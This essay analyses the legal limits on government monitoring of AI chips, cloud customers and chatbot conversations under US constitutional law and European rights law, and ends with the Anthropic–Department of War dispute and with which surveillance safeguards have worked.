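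Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine is left. The Court compared location history with emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, concludes that the doctrine no longer applies to digital services of this kind. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which welcomed the ruling, cautions that the comparison was a passing remark and isn't yet law. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy objects that telephones and banks were also indispensable in the 1970s, so the Court's reason for treating them differently is weak. The objection is a good one, but the Court didn't overrule the older cases, and officials can still rely on them for bank records and dialled numbers.

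### Inspecting a data centre

Businesses have Fourth Amendment rights, though weaker ones than people have at home. Inspectors can enter businesses in a few "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest, the warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

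*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made it harder to add businesses to the list of closely regulated industries. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the rule down, five votes to four, because owners couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. The Court held that hotels didn't qualify, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

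The owner of a data centre with 32,000 AI chips would find that last point harder to argue, at least if Congress had passed a detailed law about catastrophic risk. But a regulator doesn't need to win this argument, because in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Court let workplace safety inspectors get warrants for businesses they had no reason to suspect, as long as they chose them under a neutral plan. If a law covered 40 data centres and officials drew ten by lot each year, a judge could issue a warrant for every visit.

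Such a warrant would let inspectors count chips and check seals, but it wouldn't automatically let them read the data on the machines, which may include a hospital's patient records. The Constitution offers much less protection abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover a search of a foreigner's property in Mexico, so a Malaysian company probably couldn't use the amendment to resist American location checks on its chips.

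### Demanding a cloud firm's customer list

The cloud firm is in roughly the same position as the Los Angeles hotels. Officials can subpoena its list without probable cause, but the firm must be able to challenge the demand before complying. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests*, *Chatrie* gives businesses stronger grounds to challenge requests that are too broad.

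The customers have less protection than the firm. Names, payments and hours of use look much more like the bank records in *Miller* than like a record of someone's movements. The Supreme Court upheld the main reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, so a law requiring cloud firms to identify and report large customers would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. Even the 2024 proposal to identify every foreign customer might have survived one.

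The First Amendment may do more to protect a list of people. California used to demand the names of major donors from about 60,000 charities, saying it needed them to catch fraud. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the demand because the state hardly ever used the names in investigations and could have asked for them when it suspected a charity. The state had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. A court might well apply this ruling to a list of everyone who uses a chatbot built for a church or a political campaign, because such a list would reveal a lot about people's beliefs, unlike a list of companies renting thousands of chips.

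### Reading conversations with a chatbot

Police would be unwise to ask an AI company for a suspect's chats without a warrant. The NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, reads *Chatrie* as setting a two-part test: how sensitive the data is, and whether the user wanted another party to see or use it rather than just have a company process it. Chats are easily sensitive enough to meet the first part. On the second, users want the model to read their messages but seldom want an employee to.

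No Supreme Court ruling settles whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* says protection for chat histories may depend largely on the limits of the third-party doctrine. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, says that before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. Lawyers on a panel reported by Perkins Coie warned that a chatbot's design could matter too. If a user connects several outside plug-ins, more companies can see the conversation, and a judge might decide that it is no longer private.

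The largest gap is that the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. OpenAI can scan every chat under its own rules and send the worrying ones to the police. Since 1984, the Supreme Court has let officials look at what a private party has already searched and handed over. If Congress ordered companies to scan, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and defendants could challenge the scans as warrantless searches. That helps explain why American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find but not to look for it. A government that encourages scanning informally gets much of the same information with less legal risk.

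### Model weights as speech, and compulsory reports

Limits on publishing AI models also raise the question of whether model weights count as speech. The closest precedents are about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour, two votes to one. It held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. But the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, the government relaxed the rules, and the case ended without a final ruling.

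Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed but still upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the ban regulated what the code did rather than what it expressed.

Model weights fit the *Corley* reasoning better than the *Bernstein* reasoning, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of numbers as an explanation, and most people download them to run the model. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is a normal part of scientific exchange. A ban based on computing power or proven danger would probably survive if the government could show that the harm was serious and that a much narrower remedy wouldn't work. Courts would strike down a ban on models that give particular political answers. Requiring a licence before every publication would be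 the riskiest design in court, since judges dislike making people ask officials for permission to publish. They would expect at least short deadlines and a quick appeal.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech, including mandatory reports. Courts are fairly lenient when the required information is factual and uncontroversial, such as the number of chips in a training run, but stricter when it includes opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could object on similar grounds to having to publish its judgement of whether a model might cause a catastrophe. Legislators could reduce this legal risk by asking for test results and incident dates, and by keeping the more sensitive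 reports confidential.

Identity checks would probably fare well in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, even though the law also burdens adults, who have a right to view the material.

### Europe's test of necessity

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may interfere with privacy only if a law allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. This test applies whether or not someone has handed the data to a company.

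The EU's Court of Justice applied this strictly in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The court struck down the directive because it covered almost everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access. In 2016 the court ruled out national laws of the same kind.

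Governments kept their laws anyway or wrote new ones, and the court gradually allowed more retention. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited period, subject to effective review, when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, states could order retention for chosen places or groups of people. France then used the security exception to order a year's retention for everyone, and renewed the order in the following years. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling (2024), the full court allowed general retention of internet addresses to pursue even copyright infringement, provided companies keep them separate enough from other data that nobody can build a picture of a person's life.

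| EU court ruling | What it decided | Likely effect on AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Struck down retention of everyone's communication records | A log of every chatbot user's activity would be hard to defend |
| *Schrems* (2015) | General access to the content of messages violates the very essence of privacy | The Universal Log would fail without any weighing of benefits |
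| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Allowed general retention during a serious security threat, and of users' identities more broadly | Identity checks for all users might be lawful |
| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | Allowed screening of air passengers, but not by self-learning systems that change their own criteria | Officials couldn't leave a model to decide what counts as suspicious |
| *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024) | Allowed retention of internet addresses for ordinary crime, stored separately | Separate storage could make wider collection lawful |

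The air passenger case is especially useful because it concerned software that searches for rare dangers among millions of harmless people. The court noted that human reviewers had cleared at least five of every six passengers the system flagged in 2018 and 2019. It let the screening continue, but only with human review of each match and tighter limits on data storage.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that covers 46 countries, agreed with a Telegram user that a duty to weaken encryption for everyone was disproportionate. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram in 2017 to help decrypt the chats of six terrorism suspects, and the messaging service replied that it couldn't do this without weakening encryption for all its users. The court's reasoning would also count strongly against requiring a prompt scanner on every home computer.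 But Russia, which had left the convention system in 2022, ignored the judgment. The court also allows some bulk surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises the interception and others supervise it from start to finish.

European law therefore protects the content of messages most strongly and identity least. A law requiring every chatbot user to show a passport could survive a court challenge even though a law requiring a log of their questions would not.

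### What lawful monitoring can still cost

Governments find new uses for information they already hold. Singapore told residents during the pandemic that its TraceTogether app would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which still went beyond what people had agreed to.

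FBI staff can search the messages that the NSA collects under Section 702, the law behind PRISM, for Americans by name. A court opinion published in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches, including for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Tax inspectors and immigration officers would be just as tempted to search a register of AI customers.

Officials can also buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. *Chatrie* was about data that police forced Google to hand over, and it didn't decide whether an agency may pay a data broker for similar records. American intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying large amounts of commercial data about people. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never passed it.

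Monitoring also falls more heavily on some groups than others. For years after 2001, New York police mapped the city's Muslim communities, listening in cafés and recording where people prayed. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit doing this work had not produced a terrorism investigation in six years. Geofences could also be used to target particular groups. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky, quoted in Reason, warned that police could draw one around a church, a political rally or a gun shop.

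AI makes this worse by making stored data cheap to search. Suppose an agency holds a billion chatbot conversations. Paying people $30 an hour to read them, at five minutes each, would cost $2.5 billion. If the conversations average 2,000 tokens, processing them with a small model priced at 10 cents per million tokens would cost $200,000. The model will make mistakes, but a government that wants a list of its critics may tolerate many errors.

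Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that AI removes a protection people didn't know they had. He helped to report the Snowden leaks and says the NSA then had more data than it could analyse, much as nobody watches most of London's cameras. In his example, an anonymous social media account can be connected to a name because its owner once used it to log in to a delivery service. His opening account of American police using AI surveillance to break up protests is hypothetical, but he is right that the law assumed officials would only have time to look at a little of the data they could get.

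### Anthropic and the defence department

A dispute over this power began in early 2026. The American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude in military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the wording, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude it from its contracts.

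The department's spokesman said in February that it "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On this account, the restrictions were unnecessary and the real problem was a supplier claiming a say over military operations. Officials cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and said they feared the software might stop working when soldiers depended on it.

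Anthropic says that episode was a misunderstanding and that it has no back door or kill switch. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the company argues domestic surveillance would violate people's rights and that the department was punishing it for its views. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the government's action (Fortune, 2026).

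Two courts have reached different results on the government's designations of Anthropic, each under a different law. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. She found it invalid under a law about sabotage by an "adversary" and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other under a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the government did not have to show a bad motive, and that it had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

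On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

Neither court had to decide what counts as mass surveillance, or whether it would be lawful to run an AI model over purchased data on millions of Americans. If such analysis is lawful, the department could honestly promise to obey the law and Anthropic could still honestly say its clause was necessary. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), objecting to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. He has a point, since voters can remove a president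 but not a company's board. But his argument works only if the law itself limits surveillance, and it mostly doesn't limit the use of purchased data. A contract clause protects the public only until the customer finds a supplier that doesn't insist on one, but Congress could define mass surveillance and ban it, which would give both sides what they say they want.

### Which safeguards have held

Critics sometimes understate the case for lawful monitoring. In *Chatrie*, police used a geofence search of 19 accounts to identify an armed robber whom witnesses and cameras hadn't identified. Defenders say the right response to abuse is better control: a judge's approval, an expiry date for the power, outside reviewers, and data kept from investigators until they need it. All four have been tried, with mixed results.

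Warrants are a stronger safeguard when they name a suspect or a narrow place than when they authorize bulk requests, because in a bulk request the judge approves a method without knowing whom it will expose. Jacobs reports in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* that Google received its first geofence request, a type of bulk request, in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The penalty for a bad warrant is also small if prosecutors can still use the evidence.

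Expiry dates have ended at least one surveillance power. Congress let the law behind the telephone records programme lapse in March 2020, after the NSA had given up the programme's replacement. But Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the last renewal widened the definition of companies that must help with surveillance, reportedly to include data centres. An expiry date guarantees a debate, but legislators may use it to expand the power.

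Independent reviewers have been better at finding the truth about surveillance programmes than at changing them quickly. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged the telephone programme nearly useless, but the programme ran for almost two more years. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which left it with too few to issue reports. Reviewers offer little protection against a government that can dismiss them. Secrecy also makes programmes hard to challenge in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that anyone was watching them.

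Changes to the search system itself have worked better. In 2021 the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, so staff had to opt in, and it began requiring approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million that year to about 119,000 in 2022. Some of the drop came from the end of one large cyber investigation, which accounted for well over half the 2021 total, but other searches still fell by roughly nine-tenths.

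Google began storing location history on users' phones instead of its servers, so it has much less to hand over when police bring a geofence warrant. Police can still seek a warrant for a particular suspect's phone. An AI company could do something similar by deleting ordinary chats within days or by encrypting them with a key that only the user holds, but it would then have fewer past chats it could review when a user turned out to be dangerous.
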